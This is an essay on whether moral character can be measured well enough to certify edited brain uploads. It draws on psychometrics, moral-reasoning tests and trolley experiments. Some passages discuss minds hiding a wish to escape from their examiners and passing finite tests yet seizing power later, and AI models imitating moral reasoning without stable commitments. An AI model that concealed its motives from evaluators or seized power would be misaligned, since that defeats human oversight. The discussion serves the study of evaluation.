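# Measuring moral character well enough to certify an enhanced mind

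## Edited uploads and the idea of testing them before trusting them

An upload is a human mind run as software from a detailed model of a particular brain. Neuroscientists more often call it a whole brain emulation, and nobody has made one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers would try. They would record the living brain's activity, then preserve the dead tissue, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and trace the connections between its nerve cells. From that wiring, they would build a computer model that reproduces the recorded activity. The report distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary can imitate the diarist's style,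 but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters for judging character because an imitation of a kind person may be kind only in the sorts of situations its makers had data for.

Once a mind is software, its operator can copy it, save its state and restore it later, run it faster, or alter it. Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explored some of the consequences in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He imagined an employer who saves an upload at its most alert, starts a fresh copy for each short task and deletes the copy when the task is done. An experimenter could try different ways of teaching on thousands or millions of copies and build the next generation from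 the best. Changes to the software could mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic differences. Shulman expected most such changes to leave the mind impaired or ill, and a few to improve it. An edited upload is one whose software somebody has altered to change its dispositions. For moral character, the hope is that an edit could make a mind more honest or more benevolent than the person it came from.

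The technology is a long way from any of this. In March 2026, Eon Systems showed a model of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, driving a simulated body that walked to food, stopped to groom itself and ate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) says that engineers chose by hand how strongly the brain's signals should steer the body, that separately trained controllers moved the legs, and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing. After a run of similar demonstrations by hobbyists, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in September, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), "We have not uploaded flies." A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's, according to Zanichelli and colleagues' online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.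 The largest piece of human brain mapped down to single connections measures about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* estimates that even a complete mouse map is another 10 to 15 years away. Stanford University's planned "digital twin" of the human brain will be an AI model trained on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people, so it will not model any one of them, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

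With no upload to examine, what anyone knows about measuring character comes from people and, more recently, from AI models.

### Why anyone would want a certificate

A certificate here is a public statement, which others will act on, that a mind meets a stated standard of trustworthiness. The case for certification starts with the fact that uploads can be copied. Shulman pointed out that a government could copy a single saved upload billions of times to staff its army, police and bureaucracy, and could even assign one copy to watch each resident. It could also replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, to stop the staff from drifting away from their original outlook. Shulman thought that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent tyranny. Which it did would depend heavily on the character of one mind. An ordinary civil service has some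 protection against a dishonest recruit because the recruit's colleagues are different people and some of them will object, whereas copies of a dishonest mind would all share the same weakness.

One response is to choose the original carefully. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes a procedure for choosing the first person to upload, borrowing from the selection of astronauts and of donors to the Human Genome Project. It would exclude people with certain psychiatric diagnoses and anyone convicted of a violent crime. Applicants would fill in a general form, and the organizers would drop those outside the age limits or with a history of brain injury. The rest would take tests of personality, values and intelligence, made long and a little tedious to discourage half-hearted applicants. A small group would then live with one another and the research team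 for as long as the project could afford. Feygin et al. expected this shared residence to show applicants as they naturally are. That seems optimistic, because the applicants would know the researchers were watching and would be competing for a form of immortality.

There is also some worry about who would apply. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) asked whether people with antisocial traits look more kindly on mind uploading. They recruited 1,043 people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and kept 1,007 English-speaking adults after dropping careless or hurried respondents. Each filled in a 27-item questionnaire on Machiavellianism (a calculating, manipulative outlook), psychopathy and narcissism, all within the ordinary range. They then read a story in which tiny robots replace a scientist's neurons one by one, his body falls to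 the floor, and he wakes up inside a computer. Finally, they answered nine questions about how far they approved of what he had done.

Approval had weak correlations with Machiavellianism (0.18) and psychopathy (0.15) and almost none with narcissism (−0.01), on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Sensitivity to sexual disgust was more closely related to approval than any of the three, at −0.32. The researchers had preregistered a prediction about psychopathy, but that link lost its statistical significance when they refined their model. The Machiavellianism result, which gave the paper its title, came from an exploratory analysis they added afterwards. Participants said only whether a fictional scientist had acted rightly, not whether they would like to be uploaded. So the survey gives a modest reason to screen volunteers, but hardly supports the idea that manipulative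 people would be the first to sign up.

Some writers think that choosing a good person to upload would do little to make the upload trustworthy. They point out that having human desires is different from caring about other people's desires, and that societies of ordinary people already need locks, police and courts. An upload that had made itself far more intelligent than everyone else would be beyond the reach of those checks, and even a conscientious one might end up running other people's lives for their own good. They also note that very few autocrats have served their subjects well, though this evidence is weaker than it looks because people who fight their way to absolute power are not a random sample of humanity. If these writers are right, certifying that an upload is as decent as a decent human would not be enough. The editors would have to produce a character that no human has yet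 shown under such conditions, and testers would have no known example of a passing mind to check their tests against.

### Shulman's proposal

Shulman's 2010 paper contains an early suggestion for how to do the testing, in a few sentences of a discussion of labor productivity. He argued that the methods that breed productive uploads could also produce uploads "with trusted motivations". Every copy of a saved upload starts with that upload's motives and loyalties. Developers could put such copies through "exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations, and direct observation of their emulation software" to form a clear picture of their loyalties.

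The suggestion relies on copying the mind being tested, which no examiner of humans has been able to do. People remember the tests they have taken, but an examiner of uploads can test one copy to destruction and then employ another that never saw the test. The result should hold for the second copy when it starts running, but less well as time passes, since copies with different experiences may come to want different things. Shulman's answer was that the copies would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values had moved far. In effect, the certificate would cover a saved state running for only that long.

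That answer suits some jobs better than others. A guard can perhaps start each shift from the same saved state, but a judge or a minister has to remember last month. Shulman allowed for saving a new state after a copy has learned something, but each new state is a slightly different mind, so its test results are out of date. The scheme also needs uploads that accept their own deletion. Shulman called groups of such uploads superorganisms and argued that competition would favor them. However, an upload with ordinary feelings about its own survival would have a strong motive to keep its examiners from discovering any wish to escape.

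A test of "loyalties" would not show that a copy is good, because a copy devoted to a tyrant would pass the tyrant's own test. Elsewhere in the paper, Shulman hoped that people could shape early uploads "in benevolent directions, through careful selection, testing, and cultivation". Benevolence is harder to test for than loyalty to a named party, if only because philosophers disagree about what moral goodness is. Shulman did not estimate how accurate any of the proposed methods would be. Psychologists have studied the accuracy of tests on people for about a century, so it makes sense to borrow their terms.

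### How to read a measurement of character

An instrument is any procedure that yields a score for character, such as a questionnaire, a set of moral dilemmas, a rating by colleagues, a task in which people have a chance to cheat, or a brain scan. The criterion is the conduct that the instrument is supposed to predict. *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) gives the example of a college admissions officer who wants to know which applicants will do well. Whatever the officer knows about an applicant beforehand is the instrument, first-year grades are the criterion, and the officer might treat a grade average of 2.5 as the benchmark for success. The college finds out within a year how good its predictions were, at least for the students it admitted. For an upload, the criterion would be conduct while holding great power, which nobody can observe until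 after the upload has been certified. Researchers therefore have to use substitutes, such as small temptations in a laboratory or records of misconduct at work, and much of any dispute over an instrument is about how well the substitute represents conduct with great power.

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same mind agree. One can measure a person again a month later, or treat the questions in one questionnaire as repeated measurements and check whether the answers are consistent. Laakasuo and colleagues did the latter. After dropping a few questions that fitted badly, they estimated reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.80 for psychopathy, 0.83 for Machiavellianism and 0.91 for approval of uploading. In the standard theory, reliability limits how closely an instrument can agree with anything outside it, because its correlation with any criterion cannot exceed the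 square root of its reliability, which is about 0.89 for a reliability of 0.80.

Validity is how well a score reflects the trait it is said to measure when it is used for a particular purpose. A reliable score can still be invalid, since a person who lies in the same way to every question gets a very consistent score. Validity also depends on the purpose, so the same questions could be fairly valid for research and close to worthless for a certificate. One statement in the survey's questionnaire reads "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way." An anonymous volunteer paid four euros has little reason to deny this, though even here the study lists the wish to look good among its limits. A candidate for uploading who does like clever manipulation has a much stronger reason to deny it.

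Researchers usually report how well an instrument predicts a criterion as a correlation, r, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two measures rise and fall together. To compute it, they express each person's score and conduct as distances above or below average, in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), then multiply each person's two numbers and take the mean of the products. If high scorers mostly behave well and low scorers mostly behave badly, most of the products are positive and so is r.

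The trouble with r is that it corresponds to nothing a person can picture. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, derived a translation. Pick two people at random. If scores and conduct both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution jointly, the chance that the one with the higher score also behaves better is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

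with the arcsine in radians. A short geometrical argument shows why. Take the difference between the two people's scores and the difference between their conduct, each in standard units. These differences also have correlation r, so one can write the second as r times the first plus √(1 − r²) times an independent random quantity with the same spread. Plot the first difference and the independent quantity as a point on a plane, and every direction from the center is equally likely. The higher scorer is also the better behaved whenever the point lands in either of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Together the wedges fill 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of the circle.

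Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, a teaching note on the statistic, tabulates the results:

| Correlation (r) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the higher scorer also behaves better | 50% | 53% | 56% | 60% | 63% | 67% | 75% | 86% |

A coin toss gives 50%, so an instrument with r = 0.2 does six percentage points better. In figures Karl Pearson published in 1896, the heights of fathers and sons have a correlation of 0.4, so if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son. With the survey's correlation of 0.18, the more Machiavellian of two respondents approves more of uploading in about 56 pairs out of 100. The formula is only a rough guide for conduct that is far from normally distributed, such as serious betrayals of trust, which are rare.

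A certifier would pass minds that score above some cutoff rather than compare random pairs. Liu and colleagues extend the method to that case and show how much the results depend on the cutoffs. Two American aptitude tests, one for college and one for the armed forces, have a high correlation of 0.767. Of the people who score above 22 on the college test, a little better than average, 83% reach the upper half on the military one, but only 43% reach the top fifth. With a weaker instrument, at r = 0.3, the same mathematics implies that about 71% of those in the top tenth of scorers behave better than average, and about 3% belong to the worst tenth. An employer hiring a hundred different people from that top tenth might tolerate three bad ones, but someone who picks one upload from it and makes a hundred copies takes a 3% risk that all hundred are bad.

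## What a certificate of good character would have to claim

That arithmetic assumes that somebody already knows what counts as behaving better. In *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person’s Overall Moral Goodness*, the psychologist Sun and the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2025) describe what a "moralometer", a hypothetical instrument, would need in order to rank people by how good they are overall. They wrote the paper partly as adversaries, and Sun is the more hopeful of the two, but both doubt that anybody will build one accurate enough to judge an individual. Their argument is mostly conceptual and sets four requirements. A certificate that an upload is good would have to meet all four.

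### Four requirements for measuring goodness

A certificate of good character would first have to claim that there are general facts about how good a person is. Moral skeptics deny that there are any moral facts. Relativists think that what is right differs between groups, and particularists think it depends on details that nobody can write down in advance. Sun and Schwitzgebel set aside the extreme versions, on which even genocide would not deserve universal condemnation, but they take the moderate ones seriously. For example, the age of sexual consent is 16 in Cuba and 18 in Turkey, and perhaps neither is more correct. Keeping a $100 windfall may look selfish until one learns that it will help pay for a child's dental work. Judges are more likely to apply the wrong standards to somebody whose life is very different from theirs, and an upload's life would differ from its judges' lives more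 than any foreigner's does. Nobody has settled, for instance, what a mind owes to its copies, or whether deleting one is more like ending a shift or killing somebody.

Even if such facts exist, they may be of little use to a certifier. Psychologists distinguish a trait, which causes behavior, from an index, which only sums things up. Socioeconomic status is an index, since a pay rise increases a person's status but the status does not cause the pay rise. Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that goodness could also be an index, and would then exist even if situationists are right that circumstances explain conduct better than character does. But a high score for past acts is a reason to expect more good acts only if something lasting in the mind produced them. An index alone is therefore not enough for a certifier, who has to predict conduct in a post the upload has never held.

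The measure must also cover the right traits. Students at two American universities agreed almost perfectly (r = 0.98) about which personality traits matter morally, rating honesty and compassion high and sociability low. Agreement is weaker across political lines, since American conservatives give more weight than liberals to loyalty, purity and respect for authority. A whole society can also be wrong, as many were when they accepted slavery, and testers who relied on common sense then would have certified slaveholders. Testers could use an ethical theory instead, but they would first have to choose among several rivals.

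Then the measure must weigh those features correctly. There may be no common scale for deciding whether a stingy but fair person is better than a generous one who plays favorites. Even so, Sun and Schwitzgebel think that extreme cases are easy (Stalin was worse than Martin Luther King, whatever virtues Stalin had) and that close ones often have no exact answer. But developers choosing among carefully selected and edited uploads would mostly face close cases.

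The last requirement is that a score mean the same thing for everyone. This depends partly on who decides what counts as moral.

### Flexible and fixed measures

With a flexible measure, the judge decides what counts as moral. In the simplest version, the judge, who may be an acquaintance or the person in question, answers "How moral is this person?" on a scale from 0 to 100. With a fixed measure, the researcher decides beforehand what counts, for example by defining morality as the average of scores for compassion, honesty, fairness and loyalty. Schwitzgebel notes in a blog summary, *The Conceptual and Methodological Challenges of Developing a Moralometer* (2025), that behavioral and physiological measures are always fixed.

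Flexible measures fail when the judge has bad values. Adolf Eichmann, who organized the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps, appears to have thought highly of his fellow Nazis' characters. A panel of Eichmanns would give one another high marks and agree closely, so their ratings would look reliable.

Fixed measures fail when the same act means different things for different people. A researcher who counts donations gives equal credit for $10 from a millionaire and $10 from someone who can barely afford food. Sun and Schwitzgebel consider purely flexible measures untenable and fixed ones better but still flawed. They expect any practical measure of overall goodness to have at best a small to medium correlation with actual goodness. By the usual convention that means roughly 0.1 to 0.3, so the higher scorer would be the better person in 53 to 60 pairs out of 100. The expected correlation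 is an informed guess, since nobody has a true record of people's goodness to compare with the scores.

### Why narrower claims are easier to support

Sun and Schwitzgebel suggest measuring one virtue, conduct in one role, or one kind of act, and claiming no more than that. Kant held that one should not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding, while consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, generally think one should. Both sides agree that it would be a lie, so they could accept the same honesty score while disagreeing about how morally good the person is.

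A narrower claim also needs fewer weights. Suppose morality consisted of four virtues with four parts each. A measure of honesty would have to weight only the four parts of honesty, while a measure of overall goodness would have to weight the parts of every virtue and then the virtues themselves. Sun and Schwitzgebel rate every conceptual requirement that poses a "major difficulty" for overall goodness as only a "significant difficulty" for honesty or compassion.

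Even certifying honesty alone would not be easy. The philosopher Christian Miller counts five kinds of behavior in it: telling the truth, not stealing, following fair rules, keeping reasonable promises and giving a complete account of the facts. An edited upload might stop lying but still mislead people with carefully chosen truths. Claims about a single act avoid most of this difficulty. Researchers who want to know whether a philosophy class leads students to eat less meat can look at what the students eat, without asking whether vegetarians are kinder.

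Two of Sun and Schwitzgebel's recommendations are awkward for a certifier. They want researchers to make scoring understandable so that others can challenge it. They accept that people could then learn how to look good, and their remedy is to avoid drawing conclusions about individuals, but a certificate is such a conclusion. They do leave room for using a "good enough" instrument as one factor among many, perhaps in judging political candidates, but that is much less than certifying someone.

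### Three possible certificates

The first certificate would claim that an edited upload **is good**. Its issuers would have to meet all four requirements and probably also show that the upload acts well for the right reasons, because a mind that keeps the rules out of fear may break them once it has nothing to fear. Researchers who evaluate AI models have run into the same problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes how Haas and colleagues (2026) separate moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for appropriate reasons. A model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments, which they call the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists two more difficulties from Haas and colleagues: moral judgment depends on many interacting considerations, and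 a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks. A faithful upload should at least have one particular person's outlook, but after an edit, testers would have to check that it still had a single outlook.

The claim that an upload **is more honest than before the edit** is much more modest. Testers could put an edited copy and a saved, unedited copy through the same situations and compare them. The copies would share a past and a culture, so a fixed measure that is biased between rich and poor people should treat both copies alike. Testers would not need to know how honest the average person is, but they would need an agreed definition of honesty and enough trials to rule out chance. If the edited copy lied less but broke more promises, they would also have to decide how much each counts. Even then, the more honest copy may not be honest enough for high office, as with a habitual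 liar who now lies half as often.

The claim that an upload **will not seize power when it could** requires the least moral theory to test. A socialist and a libertarian can usually agree on whether a general has staged a coup. Some cases would be borderline, such as an adviser who becomes indispensable by giving good advice, but testers could settle many of them in advance.

Evidence for this claim is hard to get because "will not" covers every future occasion, including some that no tester can stage. A mind that would seize power on one occasion in a thousand has a 37% chance of passing a thousand independent tests, and if it then filled a million posts, it would soon seize power in some of them. Sun and Schwitzgebel describe a similar trade-off in people. The acts that reveal most about character, such as killing someone or heroically saving a life, are too rare to distinguish most people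 from one another. Common laboratory tests, such as whether somebody lies about a coin toss for money, are easy to run but may reveal little about conduct elsewhere. So this certificate would depend on tests in which the upload believed that it really could take power, or on an understanding of how it makes its decisions.

### Whether questions mean the same after an edit

The honesty certificate has a problem of its own if testers rely on questionnaires. Psychologists say that a test has measurement equivalence, or measurement invariance, when its items measure the same thing in different groups. *Position* (2025), which argues against using human tests on AI, treats this as a necessary condition for comparing groups at all. In a simple version, one can write a person's answer to a question as

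answer = a + b × trait + error

where *a* is the starting level of the answers and *b* is how strongly they depend on the trait. The question works equivalently in two groups if *a* and *b* are the same in both. If they differ, two people with the same score can have different amounts of the trait.

Suppose an edit makes a mind more honest, which alone would raise its answer to "I am honest with people" by half a point on a five-point scale. The edit also gives the mind a stricter idea of honesty, which lowers *a* by a full point, so the score falls by half a point and the edit looks like a failure. If the edit instead made the mind more lenient with itself, the score could rise with no improvement in conduct. Comparing the score with published norms would not help, because the norms come from unedited humans and depend on their values of *a* and *b*.

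Something like this happens even to people whose minds no one has edited. Patients sometimes change their standards, change what matters most to them, or redefine the thing they are rating, which health researchers call response shift. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, of which 130 detected at least one such shift. However, shifts appeared in only 793 of the 4,868 effects that researchers had examined (16%). Changes in standards were typically about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

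Treatment for depression is a closer comparison because it deliberately changes the mind that fills in the questionnaire. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* describes a trial with 155 patients, whose standards shifted so that they overstated their symptoms after treatment and their improvement looked smaller than it was. The shift was greater after psychotherapy than after medication. But a study of 320 adolescents found a shift in the opposite direction, so testers cannot simply apply a standard correction. These questionnaires measure health, not character, but an edit to a mind's honesty might well change its idea of honesty too.

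Tests designed for humans can fail badly on unfamiliar minds such as language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that Dorner and colleagues (2023) gave three language models a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits found in humans. The usual check of internal consistency could still give good results. An edited upload would presumably be much more like a human than these models.

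Uploads would partly solve this problem. Some researchers look for response shift by asking patients to rate the same imaginary patient at two times. Testers could similarly ask the edited and unedited copies to rate the honesty of the same imaginary people, and a difference would suggest that the standard had moved. But they could not estimate *b* from copies of one mind, because that takes respondents who differ in the trait. They would need many different edited people.

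### When improving one disposition worsens another

Even if the questions keep their meaning and honesty rises, the edit may have changed something else. *Probing the risks of moral enhancement* (Fabiano, 2018) argues that this is a particular danger with moral dispositions, and its main example is cooperation. Groups whose members cooperate closely tend to cooperate least with other groups. The hormone oxytocin, which some writers have suggested as a starting point for moral enhancement, seems to increase generosity but also favoritism toward one's own group. Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis modeled human evolution using estimates of group size and food sharing in the Old Stone Age. In their model, cooperation could only have evolved together with parochialism, the tendency to favor one's own group even at outsiders' expense.

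Removing parochialism may be no safer. Fabiano cites research in which most people with little parochialism were individualists, who ignored group membership because they cared only about their own payoff. People who cooperated with everybody were rare. An edited upload might come to treat its copies as its group. It could then do very well on a test of cooperation with colleagues while growing hostile to everyone else.

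This evidence shows that the two dispositions go together in people, and perhaps why, but not that they are inseparable. Someone editing software might be able to separate dispositions that a drug cannot. The philosopher Allen Buchanan objects more broadly that living things are robust. They have spare parts and fairly independent systems, and they often develop normally despite small genetic changes. Fabiano replies that this robustness evolved against recurring threats such as disease and mutation, whereas our ancestors never had to survive deliberate changes to their moral dispositions. This is fair, but it shows only that evolution offers no protection, not that harm is likely.

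Fabiano calls one trait more fragile than another if the same kind of modification leads to an outcome further from what one could reasonably have expected. On this definition, testers have to look for changes that nobody predicted, as well as known side effects. A responsible honesty certificate would therefore require comparing many other dispositions before and after the modification, including the treatment of outsiders. But then somebody has to decide how much extra hostility is acceptable in return for a gain in honesty, and the narrower certificate was meant to avoid that kind of weighing.

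The edited mind is a poor judge of this. Fabiano imagines Steve, who hates violence and takes a pill to become less aggressive. The pill makes him hate violence even more, so he takes another. Eventually he decides that no number of happy lives could make up for the violence on Earth, and he favors human extinction, which would have appalled the original Steve. Even one pill could trap him by making him less angry about poverty and unwilling to get the anger back. The philosopher Thomas Douglas argues that people who have tried a mild version of something are usually better placed to judge whether to go further. Fabiano replies that this isn't true when the mild version changes the values they judge with. An upload's operator could at least restore the saved original, as long as the edited copy didn't make that decision.

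### Who sets the standard

Editors can be as biased as Steve. If the same developers edit the upload and write its test, they will probably put the same idea of goodness into both. The upload could then pass even if that idea is wrong, because passing would only show that the edit did what the developers wanted.

Sun and Schwitzgebel recommend drawing on many moral traditions and stating openly which values a measure assumes. Outside judges could help if they were not products of the same edit. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes examining the structure of an AI model's moral judgments instead of comparing them with human answers. This postpones the choice of a moral standard, but a consistent fanatic might do well on such a test.

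It would also be risky for everyone to rely on the same certificate. Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that at present, if one person misjudges somebody's character, the next may judge it more accurately. If all employers used one instrument, they would all make the same mistakes.

Rival parties would find it easiest to share a certificate that an upload won't seize power. Each would have reason to fear an upload loyal to the others, so each could write its own tests without accepting another's idea of goodness. They would still have to agree on what counts as seizing power, and a government and its opposition may well disagree about whether an emergency decree does.

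## Tests of moral judgment

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg avoided some of these disagreements by asking people about moral dilemmas and scoring their reasons, whichever side they took. Two people could disagree about an emergency decree and still get the same score. If the reasons people give also guide what they do, a certifier could learn a good deal about an upload's character by asking it questions.

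### How the tests work

In Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview, an interviewer presents three dilemmas and keeps asking for explanations. The best known is about a man called Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist has the only drug that might save her, and he charges ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz can borrow only half the money. The druggist won't lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. The interviewer asks whether he should have done it, and then whether it would matter if he didn't love his wife, or if the dying person were a stranger.

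A trained scorer assigns each reason to a stage in Kohlberg's theory of moral development by matching it to examples in a manual. *To kill or not to kill* (Ni, Burns and colleagues, 2023), a review of moral decision tests, describes six stages in three levels. People at stages 1 and 2 want to avoid punishment and get what they like. At stages 3 and 4, the "conventional" level, they care about approval, social norms and authority. At stages 5 and 6, the "postconventional" level, they follow principles they would hold whatever their group thought. "He could go to prison" would count as stage 1, "a good husband would do it" as stage 3, and "society can't work if people break laws whenever they like" as stage 4. The overall score is the average stage, weighted by how often the person used each one and multiplied by 100. Someone who reasons at stage 3 for 60% of the interview and at stage 4 for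 the rest gets 340.

The interview needs expert scorers and favors articulate people. Kohlberg's student James Rest replaced it with a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test. After each dilemma, respondents rate the importance of twelve considerations and rank the top four. For the Heinz story, these include whether a loving husband would naturally steal (stage 3), whether the community's laws will be upheld (stage 4), and what values should govern how people treat one another (postconventional). The list also includes some meaningless items that sound impressive, to detect people who choose items for how they sound.

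The consideration ranked first earns four points, the next three, then two and one. The test's P score is the percentage of all points that went to postconventional considerations. The current version has five dilemmas, for a total of 50 points, so a person who gives 20 points to postconventional considerations scores 40. A newer index, N2, is also higher when people rate selfish considerations low.

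Ni and colleagues reviewed tests with life-or-death content, with the selection of soldiers and doctors in mind. They judged only the Defining Issues Test and a scale of utilitarian attitudes to be sound measures, but considered neither a gold standard because each covers only a narrow part of moral thinking.

The other common instrument is the sacrificial dilemma. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and the respondent can switch it to a track where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of the switch and disapprove of the push, according to *Virtual Morality*, a study that staged such dilemmas in virtual reality. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) used ten such dilemmas. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate it would be to sacrifice the few, and their average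 rating served as the measure of their preference for consequentialism. Ratings were consistent across the dilemmas, with a reliability of 0.86.

It isn't obvious which end of this scale is better, since a consequentialist would want an upload to score high and a follower of Kant would want it to score low. In Bostyn et al.'s sample, higher scorers tended to enjoy hard thinking more (r = 0.23) but also to have more psychopathic traits (r = 0.24). *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory behind much of this research, objects even to labeling "do something" answers utilitarian and "do nothing" answers deontological (concerned with duties). Someone may push the man for reasons unrelated to the greater good. A certifier who used trolley dilemmas would have to choose an ethical theory, which Kohlberg's approach was supposed to avoid.

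### How well the scores predict conduct

In *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed the early research and concluded that moral reasoning and moral action are statistically related, but much more clearly in some areas than in others. The evidence was strongest for the claim that delinquents reason differently from other young people, and weaker for the claim that people at higher stages are more honest or more altruistic. He found little support for the idea that postconventional reasoners are better at resisting social pressure when they have to act. That is discouraging, because an upload serving a bad government would need that ability.

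Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo (2015), in *Moral Reasoning and Personal Behavior*, extended Blasi's collection of studies to 2013 and analyzed 151 studies together. Moral development correlated above 0.20 with altruism, real-life conduct and resistance to conformity, and the result for conformity was more encouraging than Blasi's. The correlation with honesty was lower. They describe the overall effect as closer to medium than to low and conclude that teaching people to reason morally is a sound way to improve their conduct. For a certifier, the effect is still small. At r = 0.2, if two people are compared, the one with the higher score behaves better about 56% of the time. The tests are worst at predicting honesty, which someone relying on a certificate might care about most.

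*Cognitive morality and cheating behavior in religious and secular school children* compared 125 sixth-graders. Pupils at religious schools showed a higher level of moral reasoning than pupils at secular schools and resisted temptation better in a pencil-and-paper test. But they resisted less when given a real chance to cheat, so an examiner who relied on the written tests would have chosen the wrong group as more honest.

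In *Moral reasoning and moral competence as predictors of cooperative behavior*, Miranda-Rodríguez, Leenen and colleagues (2023) gave 189 Mexican university students the Defining Issues Test and the Moral Competence Test. The second test uses similar dilemmas but scores only how consistently a person judges arguments of each stage, on both sides of a question. The students then played the prisoner's dilemma for real money. Each of the two players in this game earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Students were in groups of six to ten, and each played every other member once.

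Neither test directly predicted who would cooperate. A Defining Issues score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of cooperating by 1.11, with a margin of error from 0.95 to 1.31, and the other test did no better. But the scores did seem to matter after a partner exploited a student. Among students below the median on both tests, the odds of cooperating with later partners fell by about half each time this happened, while students above the median on both tests went on cooperating as before.

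If that result holds up, it describes a valuable trait in a powerful mind, which ought not to punish strangers for what somebody else did. But the researchers had instead predicted that high scorers on the Defining Issues Test would cooperate more overall, and that high scorers on the other test would behave more consistently. They checked eight interactions, and the pattern they report comes from two of them. One of those two barely reached statistical significance.

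### What people say they would do

Trolley dilemmas and similar tests ask about choices more than reasons, so researchers can check the answers directly by making the choice real. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each and introduced them to another volunteer, who was secretly working with the experimenters. Over 20 rounds, participants could pay up to £1 a round to weaken or cancel a painful electric shock to the other volunteer's hand. They watched each shock on what they believed was a live video. At the end, the money they had kept might be multiplied by up to ten. Another 26 people read a description of the situation and said what they would do.

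The people who only imagined the choice said they would keep £1.53 on average, while those who really had the money kept £12.52. Only 7% of the first group said they would keep anything, but everyone in the second group kept something. Of 88 other people asked to predict the outcome, 74% wrongly expected participants to be kinder when the shocks were real.

The two groups were small, and one answered a single question while the other made 20 decisions, but the gap between them is very large. The uniformity of the imagined answers may be the worst problem for a certifier, because a test on which 93% of people give the generous answer can hardly distinguish generous people from the rest.

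Imagined choices were closer to real ones when the scenario was more detailed. In a further version, 15 people met the other volunteer, felt a sample shock and worked through all 20 rounds, knowing that the money and the shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much money as people playing for real. The problem may therefore be less that the questions are hypothetical than that they are short. However, different people took each version, so the experiment compares averages and doesn't show whether a person's imagined choice predicts their real one.

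Bostyn et al. tested that in Ghent. Their students answered the ten dilemmas online and came to a laboratory one or two weeks later. There they saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. An experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the students did not know that. A separate group of 83 students only read about the situation.

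Of the 192 students who faced live mice, 16% let the five mice be shocked, compared with 34% of those who only imagined the choice. Scores on the ten dilemmas predicted the imagined choice but not the real one. Questionnaires on empathy, psychopathy and moral identity did not predict the real choice either. Students whose dilemma scores showed a stronger preference for consequentialism reported less doubt and discomfort and, if they pressed the button, did so faster.

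The headline conclusion, that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behavior, is stronger than the data support. Each step up in preference for consequentialism multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 in the imagined version and by 1.35 in the real one. The margin of error for the real figure, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, so the result could easily be chance, but the true effect could just as easily be as large as the imagined one. Only about 30 students left the button alone, which makes it hard to detect whether anything predicts that choice. The students also put the chance that no shock would come at 55% on average, so many of them suspected a test. Colman (2019) replied that in an experiment by his own group, people's judgments of what was right were related to what they did. Bostyn (2019) answered the critics by restating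 the original findings.

A later, much larger experiment did find that answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict behavior. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies with 794 participants, who could redirect a real shock from two volunteers to a third. According to the paper's summary, the hypothetical answers predicted behavior "moderately". Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an essay on the same experiments, calls the connection "only very modest".

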